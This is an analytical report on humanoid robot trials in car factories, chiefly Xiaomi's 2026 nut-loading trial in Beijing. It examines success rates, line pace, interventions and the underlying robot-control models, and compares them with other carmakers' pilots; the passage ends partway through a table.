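# Humanoid robots on car assembly lines: Xiaomi's 2026 Beijing trial compared with pilots at BMW, Tesla and other carmakers

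## Car assembly lines and how a robot's work is measured

In March 2026 the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi announced that two of its humanoid robots had worked for three hours at a station in its Beijing car plant. The robots took self-tapping nuts from a feeder and set them on a fixture for tightening (Assembly Magazine, 2026). Xiaomi reported that they succeeded in 90.2% of attempts and met the target of 76 seconds per task (ChinaEVHome, *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot*, 2026).

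The draft robotics vocabulary of the international standards body ISO (2025) defines a humanoid robot as one that has a body, head and limbs and looks and moves like a human. Carmakers use the term more loosely, and some of the models in their plants roll on wheels. Engineers disagree about whether a factory robot needs a human shape. Carmakers are considering humanoids mostly for jobs that earlier robots did not take over from people.

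### The parts of a car plant

Most car plants have the same sequence of shops. Presses stamp sheet metal into panels, and in some newer plants die-casting machines make large structural parts in one piece. Xiaomi's machine casts a rear underbody that would otherwise consist of 72 components and need about 840 welds, according to Nepori (2024), in *Inside Xiaomi's EV Factory*. The body shop joins panels and castings into a bare shell, the paint shop coats it, and final assembly adds nearly everything else, from the motor and the wiring to the seats. Alongside these shops, parts logistics workers unpack deliveries, bring parts to the line and do sequencing, which means sorting parts into the order in which the cars on the line will need them.

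Conventional robot arms dominate the early stages of car production. People in the press and body shops mainly monitor and maintain machines, and robots also do most of the painting, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?* HowToRobot's *Why the automotive industry is not as automated as it seems* estimates that a typical manufacturer has 200 to 300 robots just for turning sheet metal into a painted body. Xiaomi claims its body shop is 91% automated.

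Final assembly is less automated. Werner Geiger of the consultancy Agamus Consult told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that between 20% and 35% of it is automated in Western Europe, and BMW's new plant in Debrecen assembles its cars with human labour alone. Xiaomi's plant has 1,000 robots but still has 1,000 people on each shift, according to KrASIA's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots*. Machines in final assembly mostly do heavy or highly standardised work, such as fitting windows or joining the body to the powertrain, known as the "marriage". These machines can be fairly adaptable. At Volkswagen's plant in Emden, the marriage station identifies each arriving car and adjusts its gripping points and movements, so that different chassis and battery variants can share one line.

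Several things keep the rest manual. A body-shop line stops while its robots work, but a manual assembly line keeps moving slowly, according to *Why robots are focusing on final assembly processes* by the robot maker ABB. An earlier Assembly Magazine article describes how small position errors add up as more components go into the car, so a part added late may not fit exactly where the drawing puts it. Flexible parts are even harder to automate. Pedro Pacheco of the research firm Gartner lists installing wire harnesses, the car's bundled cables, among the jobs that in most cases only people can do. Researchers at the South Korean company Neuromeka had the same difficulty on an electric-motor line that was otherwise almost fully automated. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that workers still soldered the power cables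 by hand because the cables bend, the holes shift from part to part and the clearance is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm.

Model changes add cost. Cang Yu of the robot maker Galaxy General told Gasgoo in *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) that battery packs with the same specification may have labels in different places for different carmakers, and that the next model often arrives before a refitted line has paid for itself. Cang's company sells an alternative to such lines, but Lu Peng, who directs final assembly technology at the carmaker FAW, made a similar complaint about preset programs and fixed trajectories. Some of the reasons are not technical. Pacheco points out that many Western plants have more capacity than they need, so buying more machines is not urgent.

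According to HowToRobot, picking and preparing parts has seen only sporadic automation, even where driverless vehicles carry the finished loads. Some manual jobs also remain inside the automated shops. One of these is Xiaomi's nut station, which is in the die-casting workshop rather than in final assembly, according to Humanoid Guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Factory for Auto Assembly*.

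### Stored movements and learned ones

To program a conventional robot arm, an engineer moves it through the positions it needs, often with a handheld control unit, and stores them. In production the arm repeats those movements with little feedback from its surroundings, so if a part lies two centimetres to the left of its expected position, the gripper misses it. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words, and computes the next short stretch of movement for the robot's arms and hands. It then repeats the process with new images, rather than following a stored path. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, according to Kadam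 (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*. The definition in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) excludes systems in which the network only selects from a set of ready-made skills.

A robot running a VLA doesn't necessarily need a new program when a part is in a new position, but it may still fail. Kadam reviews evidence that some VLAs with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene. In *LIBERO-Industry*, Sung, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested five public models, four of them VLAs, on simulated factory tasks with moving conveyors, limited time windows and tight slots. Each model made 360 attempts and completed none. The models had been trained on household tasks, so the test shows how little carries over to factory tasks without further training. It doesn't predict how well a model would work if a carmaker trained it for one station.

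Neuromeka's two-armed robot combined stored movements for the predictable steps with small learned controllers for grasping the motor, inserting the cables and soldering. Each controller needed less than 20 minutes of recorded data.

### What the numbers count

Line pace is the interval at which finished cars or parts must leave the line. Engineers call it takt time, from the German word for rhythm, as Results Washington's *Glossary of Key Lean Terms* notes. They calculate it by dividing the available production time by the number of items customers want. Managing Research Library's *takt time* gives the example of a 480-minute shift and a demand for 240 items, which makes a pace of two minutes. Cycle time is how long a worker or robot takes to do its task once. If it is longer than the line pace, the station falls behind, unless the plant puts a second robot on the job.

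Success rate is the share of attempts completed correctly, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. Neuromeka's robot made 324 soldered connections on 108 motors and two of them failed, a success rate of 99.4%. Counted by motor, the rate would be 98.1% if the two failures were on different motors. Success rate also depends on the time allowed. The robot in *π*0.6* (2025) folded and labelled cardboard boxes with a success rate of about 90%, but it had 600 seconds for each box, nearly eight times the cycle time of Xiaomi's line.

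It is not entirely clear how high a robot's success rate must be. Xiaomi's founder Lei Jun said that a real factory needs 10,000 successes in a row, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots start 'internship' at auto plant* (Ma, 2026). A robot would need a success rate of 99.993% to have even a fifty-fifty chance of such a run. Human workers do not reach that rate either. The company's own figures in TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) imply that workers at the nut station succeed about 99% of the time. With an attempt every 76 seconds, a 99% success rate means one failure roughly every two hours, and a 90% rate means almost five an hour.

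Failures are more disruptive when a person has to pause, reset or correct the robot, which is called an intervention. In *Habilis-β* (2026), the company Tommoro Robotics objects that laboratory success rates usually come from single tries, with the scene carefully reset before each one, whereas in continuous work small errors build up until the robot gets stuck. It therefore ran its humanoid on a logistics job for an hour and recorded an intervention whenever the robot needed outside help or overran its time limit. The robot completed 124 tasks, with a success rate of 82.7% and an average of 137 seconds between interventions, or about 26 interventions in the hour. Zhang and Xing (2026) report in *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories* that Lei named a similar measure, mean time between failures, among Xiaomi's key metrics but said only that it was improving.

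Uptime is the share of planned working time during which the station runs. It is easy to overlook because companies tend to quote cycle times without the pauses. Kim and colleagues report 159 seconds per motor for their robot and 141 for an experienced worker. They project that the robot would still overtake the worker after about an hour, because Korean workers take a ten-minute break every hour. But the 159 seconds exclude the times when the robot slowed or stopped because a person came near. The whole run of 108 motors took about 310 minutes, or 172 seconds each. A worker with breaks averages 169, so the two are about level on those figures. There is a similar gap in the figures for Xiaomi's plant. One car every 76 seconds would be 47 an hour, but Nepori reports about 40 at full capacity. Stoppages for some 15% of the time would explain the difference, but so might loose rounding.

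ISO's draft describes teleoperation as "real-time control of motion of robot from a remote site by a human". Developers routinely and legitimately use it to record training data, but if a production count includes teleoperated work, a person did that work remotely.

A hypothetical station shows why one of these numbers cannot substitute for the others. A robot has to press a rubber plug into a car door, and a door arrives every 60 seconds. Three robots try the job for an hour each, and all three makers report a 98% success rate.

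| Robot | Cycle time | Success rate | Interventions | Uptime | Doors finished without help, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 75 s | 98% (47 of 48) | 0 | 100% | 47 |
| Often rescued | 50 s | 98% (59 of 60) | 12 | 100% | 47 |
| Often charging | 50 s | 98% (47 of 48) | 0 | 80% | 47 |

The slow robot never reaches 12 of the doors because it is still working on earlier ones. The rescued robot handles every door, but a technician has to straighten the plug in its gripper 12 times, and a technician needed every five minutes might as well fit the plugs. The third robot is quick and needs no help, but it spends 12 minutes of the hour charging. In each case 13 doors need a person. Throughput, which *π*0.6* defines as successful tasks per hour, would be 47 for the slow and charging robots but 59 for the rescued robot, because it includes the doors where the technician helped. A teleoperated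 robot might score 60 without doing any doors autonomously.

### Five stages from demonstration to permanent station

BMW Group says its own projects go through a theoretical evaluation, laboratory tests, a first test deployment under real production conditions, and then a pilot phase, always in that order. Other companies use words like "pilot" and "deployment" more loosely, so it is safer to judge a project by what an outsider can observe than by the label in a press release.

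| Stage | What the robot does | Evidence that would place a pilot here |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs a task in a laboratory, at a show or in a staged corner of a plant | Video or visitors' accounts, usually with no count of attempts |
| Practice in the plant, outside production | Trains on real parts and fixtures, but its work does not go into cars for sale | A named plant and task, with the production trial still to come |
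| Supervised trial on live production | Works at a real station for hours or days while engineers stand by | A stated duration, a success rate, a comparison with line pace |
| Regular shifts at a station | Works there week after week as part of the shift plan | Running totals of hours and parts, ideally with interventions |
| Permanent station on which production depends | Does the job with no worker held in reserve | Formal acceptance by the plant, long-run uptime, repeat orders |

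Volvo's plant in Ghent was at the practice stage in late November 2026. Robots from the Swedish-owned firm Hexagon were learning to place components in two fixtures there, and Volvo planned a wider pilot for the first half of 2027, according to Potter's *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*. Xiaomi called its March test an "internship", which TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot 'Interns' Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026) described as a careful, supervised trial. That description and the test's three-hour length put it at the third stage. A company can also be at different stages with different tasks, since a robot that works regular shifts at one station may only be practising at the next.

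The last step is the hardest to see from outside because the robot's daily work looks the same before and after it. The difference shows only when the robot stops. Geiger warns that if a fully automated station fails, large parts of the line and the people who work on it are at risk. A plant therefore has good reason to keep a worker nearby to take over, even long after the robot has become competent. While that worker is there, production does not yet depend on the robot.

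## Xiaomi's March 2026 trial at the nut station in Beijing

Lei Jun announced the trial on his WeChat account on Monday, 2 March 2026. He wrote that Xiaomi's robots had begun to load nuts and move material boxes autonomously, according to Monika's *Xiaomi's humanoid robots go into operations on auto factory floors*. Xiaomi released the figures through several channels at about the same time. Internet Info Agency (2026) attributes them to Lei, while Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line* cites a company statement on the social network Weibo. The company's engineers also wrote a technical article, condensed in English as Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi’s Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line*. The main figures match across these sources, but this is weak confirmation because they all come from Xiaomi. No report includes a count or timing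 by an outside observer.

### What the robots did

The station adds nuts to the car's die-cast floor part, presumably so that workers or machines further down the line can bolt other parts to it. The nuts are self-tapping, so they cut their own thread as a tool turns them.

An automatic feeder supplies the nuts. The robot takes one, carries it to a positioning fixture and sets it on a pin. The station's slide table and automatic locking equipment then fasten the nut to the casting. Robotics & Automation News, which worked from a Xiaomi blog post, describes the same division of labour. Wilkins reports in *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars* that Xiaomi's video shows two robots standing on legs on opposite sides of the line.

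Many reports credited the robots with more than this. World Trade Scanner's *Xiaomi Tests Self-Developed Humanoid Robots in Car Production at Barcelona Mobile Congress* (2026) describes them tightening nuts on car floors. Wilkins mistakenly refers to "lugnuts", the nuts that hold a wheel on, as does Outlook Business' *Humanoid Robots Join Xiaomi EV Line as ‘Interns’*. According to Internet Info Agency, Chinese internet users joked that nobody would need to urge Lei to tighten screws any more.

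The robots loaded a machine, which did the fastening, so the common description of the trial as "screw-fastening" overstates what they did. Engineers call this kind of work machine tending, and conventional robot arms have done it for decades where the parts always arrive in the same position. Fastening a nut properly requires turning it with the right force and stopping at the right moment. Xiaomi's station already had equipment for that, so the trial provides no evidence about whether a humanoid could do it. It does provide evidence about repeatedly picking up a small metal part and fitting it precisely onto another, which is a common kind of manual job in a car plant.

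The station was also a fairly controlled setting for the trial. The nuts came from a feeder rather than a mixed bin, and a fixture held the pin in position. The robots didn't have to search for parts or walk between workstations, at least in the steps Xiaomi described.

### Why the nuts are hard to place

The nuts have a spline inside, a ring of ridges and grooves that has to mesh with the pin, so the robot must both bring the nut to the right place and turn it to the right angle. ChinaEVHome explains that this angle changes from one nut to the next because the nut does not sit in the robot's hand the same way each time. A small error in the grasp therefore misaligns the nut with the pin.

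The pin is magnetic too. The magnet presumably keeps the nut in place until the tightening equipment takes over, but it starts to pull while the robot is still lining the nut up. A light grip makes this worse because the nut can shift between the fingers.

A person would deal with all this mostly by feel, turning the nut a little until it drops onto the pin, and Xiaomi's robots did something similar. ChinaEVHome reproduced pictures of successful placements, some direct and others in which the hand rotated the nut, moved it sideways or made a second adjustment. Xiaomi combined camera images, fingertip sensors and joint positions because changing light and blocked views made cameras unreliable on their own, as did unexpected contact for touch. It used its VLA, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), and *TacRefineNet* (2025), a model that corrects a grasp by touch. World Trade Scanner's report that the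 robot relies "solely on tactile sensing" for the correction is accurate for the correction model but not for the robot as a whole.

Xiaomi Tech lists the typical failures: the spline and pin did not line up and the nut jammed partway, the nut went onto the pin but fitted loosely, or the robot missed the pin altogether. Some of these probably cause more trouble than others. A simple sensor can detect an empty pin, but a tilted nut is harder to notice, and if the tool drives it in anyway, the thread may come out crooked and damage an expensive casting. Xiaomi did not say how many failures of each kind there were.

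### The 90.2% success rate

The published 90.2% success rate is for installation on both sides together, according to World Trade Scanner, so a cycle in which only one robot placed its nut would count as a failure. Xiaomi could have published a higher success rate for each robot separately.

Xiaomi did not publish the number of attempts, so the following figures are this report's estimates. If the line ran at its fastest pace of one cycle every 76 seconds for the full three hours, and the robots made one attempt per cycle, they made about 142 attempts and failed about 14 times, or once every 13 minutes on average.

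This estimate fits Xiaomi's 90.2% success rate if the robot made 143 attempts and failed 14 of them. With 142 attempts and 14 failures, the rate would be 90.1%. A robot that began its first attempt at the start of the three hours would have begun its 143rd eight seconds before the end. The match is weak evidence, though, because several other combinations, such as 13 failures in 133 attempts, would also give 90.2%.

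The 95% confidence interval for the trial, roughly the range of underlying success rates that could plausibly have produced the result, is about 84% to 94%. Another three hours with the same robots could easily have ended at 87% or 93% by chance, so a small difference between this trial and another company's would mean little. The whole interval is below the roughly 99% success rate of Xiaomi's human workers. If the line ran more slowly, at the 40 cars an hour that Nepori reported for the plant, there would have been 120 attempts and about 12 failures, and the interval would be about the same.

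This calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to fail, whatever happened on the previous one. Failures may come in clusters, for example when a jammed nut stays on the pin or a fingertip sensor slips out of place. In that case the 142 attempts provide less information than independent attempts would, and the interval should be wider. Xiaomi also hasn't said whether this was its only three-hour run. If it made several and published the best, 90.2% would overstate what the robots usually achieved.

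The robots succeeded on both sides in 90.2% of cycles. If the two sides failed independently, each succeeded about 95% of the time, because 0.95 times 0.95 is about 0.902. Each robot would then have failed about seven times. The sides may not have been independent, since they shared a station and the same software. Even so, the average success rate per side must have been between 90.2%, if the robots always failed in the same cycle, and 95.1%, if they never did.

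The accounts of the trial also leave out how many nuts each robot placed in a cycle. The success rate per nut was about 95% if each robot placed one, or about 97.5% if each placed two and all four nuts had the same independent chance of failure. Wilkins mentions that in February the British firm Humanoid reported a success rate of over 90% for stacking totes, the plastic boxes that plants use to move parts. Humanoid's robots had a fixed base and handled much larger objects, so the similar percentage doesn't mean that they were as capable as Xiaomi's.

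Lu Weibing, Xiaomi's president, described the result more loosely to CNBC at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona. He said the robots had completed about 90% of their assigned work in three hours, and TechRepublic's report of the interview includes both nut installation and moving materials in that work. Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Trials Humanoid Robots at China EV Factory Assembly Line* reports that the pair "can complete 90% of assigned work within three hours", which could mean that they ran out of time for the rest. The company's technical article gives a figure of 90.2% and applies it only to the nut station. There is no published success rate from March for moving boxes.

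### Keeping up with the line

The line's pace is 76 seconds, and Lu said the robots were able to keep up with it. Their own cycle time could have been 75 seconds or 40. Wilkins took 76 seconds to be the time the robots needed, and concluded that they were slow and that two people could surely do the job faster. A very fast robot would still have to wait for the next casting, so extra speed at this station would be useful only if one robot could then load both sides or do another job in between.

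The technical article says only that the robots met the line's fastest pace. Xiaomi did not say whether they finished within 76 seconds in every cycle or only on average, or whether it counted cycles over the limit as failures or left them out. It is also unclear whether the line ran at its fastest pace for all three hours.

The robots may have had little time to spare. Lu told CNBC that keeping up was the biggest challenge. In the same article that reported success at 76 seconds, Xiaomi's engineers said they still needed breakthroughs in production pace before wider use, as well as in pass rate, whole-body coordination and hand efficiency. The engineers may have been thinking of harder stations, though, where a worker does more in the same 76 seconds.

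The labour saving is also unclear. Xiaomi used two robots, but the reports do not give the number of people who normally work at the station. If one worker loads both sides, a pair of robots that fails every 13 minutes is far from replacing that worker. The comparison is slightly more favourable to the robots if the station normally has two workers.

A sample entry on an official form shows what Chinese planners expect of such robots. Companies and agencies use the Beijing Municipal Government's template, *人形机器人与具身智能实景实训工作计划表（模板）*, to list the workplaces where they will train humanoids, with deployment targets for November 2026. In the sample entry, a robot plugs high-voltage test connectors into battery packs. It has to position the connector to within 0.5 mm, finish within 15 seconds and succeed at least 99% of the time. The entry only illustrates how to fill in the form and does not bind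 Xiaomi, but its 99% target is at the level of Xiaomi's human workers, and the March robots were well short of that. Four months later Xiaomi reported 98% at the nut station, according to TechNode.

### Interns and the five-year plan

Xiaomi's executives acknowledged the robots' limits. Lu told CNBC that they "weren't doing an official job, more like the interns", and Lei admitted that they might still look clumsy. Lei called the trial "the first step towards stable application", which implies that stable use is still to come. World Trade Scanner's own summary changed this to a "first stable step", which is a stronger claim.

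Xiaomi was preparing other stations at the same time. Xiaomi Tech mentions handling material boxes and attaching badges, and World Trade Scanner adds removing protective films. Xiaomi released no durations or success rates for these jobs in March, so they are best treated as demonstrations or practice until it does.

Lei also said he expected large numbers of humanoid robots to work in Xiaomi's factories within five years. Zhang and Xing quote him as saying "I predict", while TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026) describes it as a plan. Either way, it is a statement of intent, and World Trade Scanner notes that Xiaomi did not give a number of robots, a cost per robot or a schedule for introducing them.

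TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots to be deployed across its factories* (2025) reported the same expectation on 1 December 2025, three months before the company published any results from the nut station. Lei also said then that he wanted to bring the robots into homes, a market he thought could be worth a trillion yuan. Because he said "within the next five years" both times, the deadline moved from late 2030 to early 2031. The delay is trivial, but it is hard to hold a company to a five-year target that restarts whenever someone repeats it. Lu was more cautious and told CNBC that it was too early to say how big the robotics market would become.

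### What Xiaomi did not disclose

The largest gap concerns human help. World Trade Scanner reports that the robots worked for three hours "without human intervention", whereas TechRepublic says Xiaomi had not released the number of times operators stepped in. Both could be right, depending on what counts as stepping in. By the estimate above, about 14 cycles ended with at least one nut jammed, loose or missing. The robots may have cleared the pins themselves and carried on, or a technician may have removed the bad nuts by hand without touching the robots, and Xiaomi still counted the run as autonomous. Tommoro Robotics published its interventions for a run of only one hour, so it seems reasonable to ask Xiaomi to publish its own.

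*Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (2025), one of the papers that Xiaomi's technical article links to, describes a training method in which a person physically corrects the robot while it practises. Software turns each correction into an instruction in words, and the robot then learns from these instructions. Such corrections are a normal part of training, so they are not evidence that anybody corrected the robots during the three hours in the factory.

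TechRepublic also asked whether the 90% includes tasks that the robots only partly completed. It excludes tasks where only one side was good, because the rule required both. The pictures of successful placements suggest that Xiaomi accepted a nut that needed a second adjustment, which seems fair if the robot made the adjustment itself and in time. It is less clear how Xiaomi counted a nut that fitted loosely but that the equipment still tightened. Xiaomi lists loose fits among its failures, but it has not said whether someone inspected every nut or it relied on the station's sensors.

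It is equally unclear how a failure affected production. The line may have stopped, the casting may have gone to a repair area, or a worker may have put the nut in place before the tightening began. The effect also depends on how closely the die-casting workshop is tied to the rest of the plant. Many plants keep a stock of parts between shops, and if Xiaomi does, a short stop at the nut station wouldn't delay any cars. The station would then be a sensible place to try out a robot that fails one time in ten, but the trial would be a weaker test of whether robots can work on a line where every stop is expensive.

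Xiaomi also has not said what happened to the castings afterwards. Humanoid Guide describes the setting as live production, and Lu spoke of "our production lines", but Robotics & Automation News could not establish which car model the parts were for. If the castings went into customers' cars, this was a supervised trial on live production, but if Xiaomi set them aside, it was closer to practice inside the plant. The company's statements suggest that the castings went into customers' cars but do not confirm it.

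A single average for three hours also hides any change over time. Fourteen failures spread evenly would suggest a steady weakness, probably in aligning the spline. If most came in the last hour, overheating motors or worn fingertips would be more likely causes, and an eight-hour shift would go much worse. Hourly figures would have distinguished the two cases, and Xiaomi must have had them, since a still from its video in ChinaEVHome's report shows on-screen performance readings for each robot.

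Xiaomi did not name the robot. Weber (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Assemble Electric Vehicles in China*, and Outlook Business both call the pair CyberOne, the name of a humanoid that Xiaomi first showed in 2022. But the name does not appear in Xiaomi Tech's article or in the remarks by Lu that other outlets quoted. Robotics & Automation News wrote only that Xiaomi appeared to be using technology related to CyberOne. Xiaomi still had not named the model in July, according to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task*.

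Later reports do not settle which model Xiaomi used in March. eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial* credits the three-hour run to a new robot that Xiaomi exhibited afterwards. By November, the robots in Xiaomi's factory videos were CyberOne 02, according to *Xiaomi khoe robot hình người đã có thể làm việc* (Văn, 2026). The March robots could have been early versions of CyberOne 02, modified versions of the original CyberOne or something in between. If Xiaomi changed the hands or the sensors after March, better software alone would not explain the improvement to 98%.

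## Xiaomi's control software and its results from July to November 2026

Xiaomi's engineers have described much of the robots' software in research papers, but these are of limited use for judging how well the robots work in the plant because the experiments took place in laboratories and simulations. The company announced its factory results separately, mostly as bare percentages.

### From camera images to a second of movement

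Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the VLA that Xiaomi used in March, takes in camera images, an instruction in words and the current positions of the robot's joints. In the laboratory tests, it produced one second of motion at a time as a batch of 30 small movements, which researchers call an action chunk.

The model's 4.7 billion parameters are divided between two networks. Most are in Qwen3-VL, an existing open model that relates pictures to text. A smaller network generates the movements. It starts from random numbers and adjusts them in five steps into a usable movement, using what Qwen3-VL has extracted from the images and the instruction. Image generators turn noise into pictures in much the same way.

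Each calculation takes about 80 milliseconds on a gaming graphics card, according to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. A robot that waited for every result would move in jerks, so Xiaomi's robot continues with its current chunk, making two or three more movements while the model computes the next one. When the new chunk arrives, the software skips the part that is already out of date. The model also receives the movements the robot is already set to make, so that the new chunk continues smoothly from the old one.

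This caused a new problem because consecutive movements are usually similar, so the network can score well in training by copying the previous ones and making little use of the camera images. Xiaomi's engineers therefore let only the first few movements of a new chunk draw on the old chunk, while the later ones have to depend on the images and the instruction. In a towel-folding test, a version without this restriction sometimes grasped several layers of cloth, failed to shake the towel flat and then kept repeating the same shake. The restricted version avoided these loops and folded 1.2 towels a minute, compared with about 1.0 for the other versions.

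Moving without pauses made the robot less precise. When it took Lego structures apart, the versions that stopped to compute succeeded slightly more often. The continuous versions reacted later and gripped less exactly, and bricks sometimes shot out of the work area. Even so, Xiaomi's continuous version sorted the most bricks per minute. The nut station presents a similar trade-off, since pauses use up part of the 76 seconds but a late reaction could jam a nut. The paper doesn't cover the factory, so it is unclear whether the robots there paused or moved continuously.

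The robot in these tests was a pair of six-jointed arms with grippers, not a humanoid. To train it, Xiaomi recorded 338 hours of teleoperated Lego work and 400 hours of towel folding. Neuromeka's much narrower controllers each needed less than 20 minutes of recordings.

### Correcting a grip by touch

TacRefineNet corrects a grasp without using cameras. Each fingertip of the robot hand has a grid of 99 pressure sensors about a millimetre apart, and the network treats their readings as a small image. An engineer first records the pressure images from a good grasp. When the robot grips the object, the network compares the new images with the recorded ones and calculates how far the wrist should move and turn. The hand then opens, moves and grips again, up to five times in the tests.

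Xiaomi trained the network entirely in simulation, on about 156,000 simulated grasps of thin plates, discs and rods. On the real hand, 80.7% of attempts ended within 10 mm and 10 degrees of the recorded grasp, according to *TacRefineNet*. The rate fell to 59.3% when the target was a randomly chosen grasp. After five corrections the average error was about 5 mm and 3.5 degrees.

That is too coarse to put a nut on a pin. At the nut station, the robot must have closed the last few millimetres another way, probably by moving the nut against the pin until it dropped into place, as Xiaomi's pictures from March suggest. In the tests the object was also clamped, so the hand could let go without dropping it. A robot holding a nut in mid-air can't let go, so it would have to correct its grip while the nut was still in the feeder or already on the pin.

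Touch is also limited because sensors can detect only shifts that change the pressure on the fingertips, and the engineers report worse results for symmetrical objects. This matters for nuts because the ridges that have to mesh with the pin are inside, where the fingers can't reach them. Turning a nut with a round outside changes almost nothing that the fingertips can measure, and a hexagonal nut feels the same after every sixth of a turn.

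### Learning by trial and keeping balance

Internet Info Agency lists reinforcement learning among the techniques in the March robots. In reinforcement learning, the software tries movements and receives a score for each result, and training makes the high-scoring movements more likely. This can help a robot learn to recover from its mistakes. Imitation alone gives it little practice at this, because recordings of skilled people contain few mistakes. Neither paper measures how much reinforcement learning contributed at the nut station.

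A humanoid on legs also has to stay upright, and stretching out an arm shifts its centre of gravity. Whole-body control therefore calculates the movements of the legs, waist and arms together. Canal Carro's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robotics 0* reports, citing Xiaomi, that the company trains balance in simulation with hundreds of millions of random disturbances. That figure describes training, so it doesn't show how often the robots stumble in the plant.

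Xiaomi's July video shows more clearly what whole-body control is for. When a part lay at the far end of a bin, the robot put one hand on the bin's edge, leaned forward and reached in with the other, according to 辛 (2026), in *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”*. A worker would also brace this way to avoid falling, which a robot arm bolted to the floor doesn't need to do.

### Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and the benchmark scores

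In July Xiaomi also released a successor model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which differed mainly in its training data. People carrying handheld grippers and cameras recorded more than 100,000 hours of manual work in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites. Such recordings need no robot, so they are much easier to collect than teleoperated ones. Another AI model captioned all of them in about two weeks. Xiaomi then trained Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on about 10,000 more hours, most of them recorded on the company's own robots in household settings, so that it could control robot arms and follow ordinary commands.

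Xiaomi's engineers tested versions with 2.6, 5.1 and 10.5 billion parameters on a 20,000-hour sample. Larger versions made smaller errors, but extra data helped more. If this also holds for factory work, owning a car plant is an advantage. QbitAI's *人形机器人开始拼真活* (2026) reports that Xiaomi collected data on 1,827 of the 2,579 standard work procedures in 16 sections of its final assembly shop to train a new robot hand, which it presented in October.

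*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports that, with less than ten hours of recordings per task on average, its model succeeded in 75% of attempts at four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5, an earlier VLA. Of the paper's results, this one matters most to a carmaker, because preparing a robot for a new station might take days of recording instead of months. But 75% is far below the success rate Xiaomi's robots had already achieved at the nut station, so much work would remain after those first ten hours.

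Several of the percentages in the papers look like the factory results, although they measure very different things.

| Test | Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 on LIBERO | Simulated household tasks | 98.7% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on RoboCasa365 | Simulated household tasks | 57.4% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on four new tasks | Real robots, outside the plant | 75% |
| TacRefineNet, fixed target | Robot hand, clamped object | 80.7% |
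| Nut station, March | Beijing plant | 90.2% |
| Nut station, July | Beijing plant | 98% |
| Panel sorting and bin folding, July | Beijing plant | 90% each |
| Panel sorting, eight-hour shift, November | Beijing plant | Not published |

The 98.7% on LIBERO is unrelated to the 98% at the nut station. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 scored 57.4% on RoboCasa365, a harder test on which the previous best score was 46.6%, so its lower score does not make it a worse model.

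It isn't clear whether Xiaomi has used the newer model in the factory. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) and QbitAI both connect it with a trial in Xiaomi's staff apartments, where a wheeled robot tidied three rooms in about half an hour. Neither names the model that controlled the factory robots in November.

### The July results

On 14 July 2026 Xiaomi announced that the success rate at the nut station had risen to 98%, one percentage point below that of its human workers. Xiaomi again counted a cycle as successful only if both sides were good. The robots had also begun two new tasks, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding empty parts bins, and succeeded in 90% of attempts at each.

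In panel sorting, a sequencing job, the robot takes a specified panel from a bin, turns round and pushes it into a narrow slot in a rack. The panels are long and soft, so they bend in the robot's hand and catch on the edges of the slot. According to 辛, when the robot meets resistance, it changes its angle slightly and tries again rather than repeating a stored movement. In bin folding, one robot sets an empty bin in front of a second robot, which folds it.

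These tasks are more varied than loading nuts, and sorting mistakes can be harder to notice. If a panel is in the wrong slot, nobody may realize until a worker further down the line reaches for it and finds a part for a different car. Xiaomi has not said what share of the failures involved wrong panels rather than dropped or jammed ones.

TechNode reported that Xiaomi also claimed this was the first time a humanoid had worked on flexible parts in a car factory continuously for a long period. In July the visible evidence was an unbroken 15-minute video. Humanoid.guide considered the claim useful "if independently substantiated" and noted that Xiaomi had given no cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, cautioned that the 98% applied to a single task and that the robots still needed human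 intervention.

The improvement at the nut station is probably real. If the July test was as short as the one in March, with about 143 attempts, a 98% success rate would mean three failures instead of 14, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. The comparison with human workers is less certain. Chinese reports give a success rate for the robots but a "qualification rate" for the workers, which may be the share of finished work that passes inspection. If so, dropping a nut would not count against a worker who then fitted another correctly. Whether the same mistake would count against a robot depends on Xiaomi's rules.

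### Failures in an eight-hour shift

Zhong (2026), in *小米人形机器人深入汽车工厂「实习」*, took the 98% as a sign that the robots could take over a worker's post. Converting the percentages into failures makes this easier to judge.

At March's pace of one cycle every 76 seconds, an eight-hour shift has about 379 cycles. July's pace may have been different, since Xiaomi published no cycle time with the 98% success rate. Christa's *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* gives the 98% alongside March's 76 seconds, but that doesn't mean the robots worked at the same speed in July.

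| | Success rate | Failures per shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
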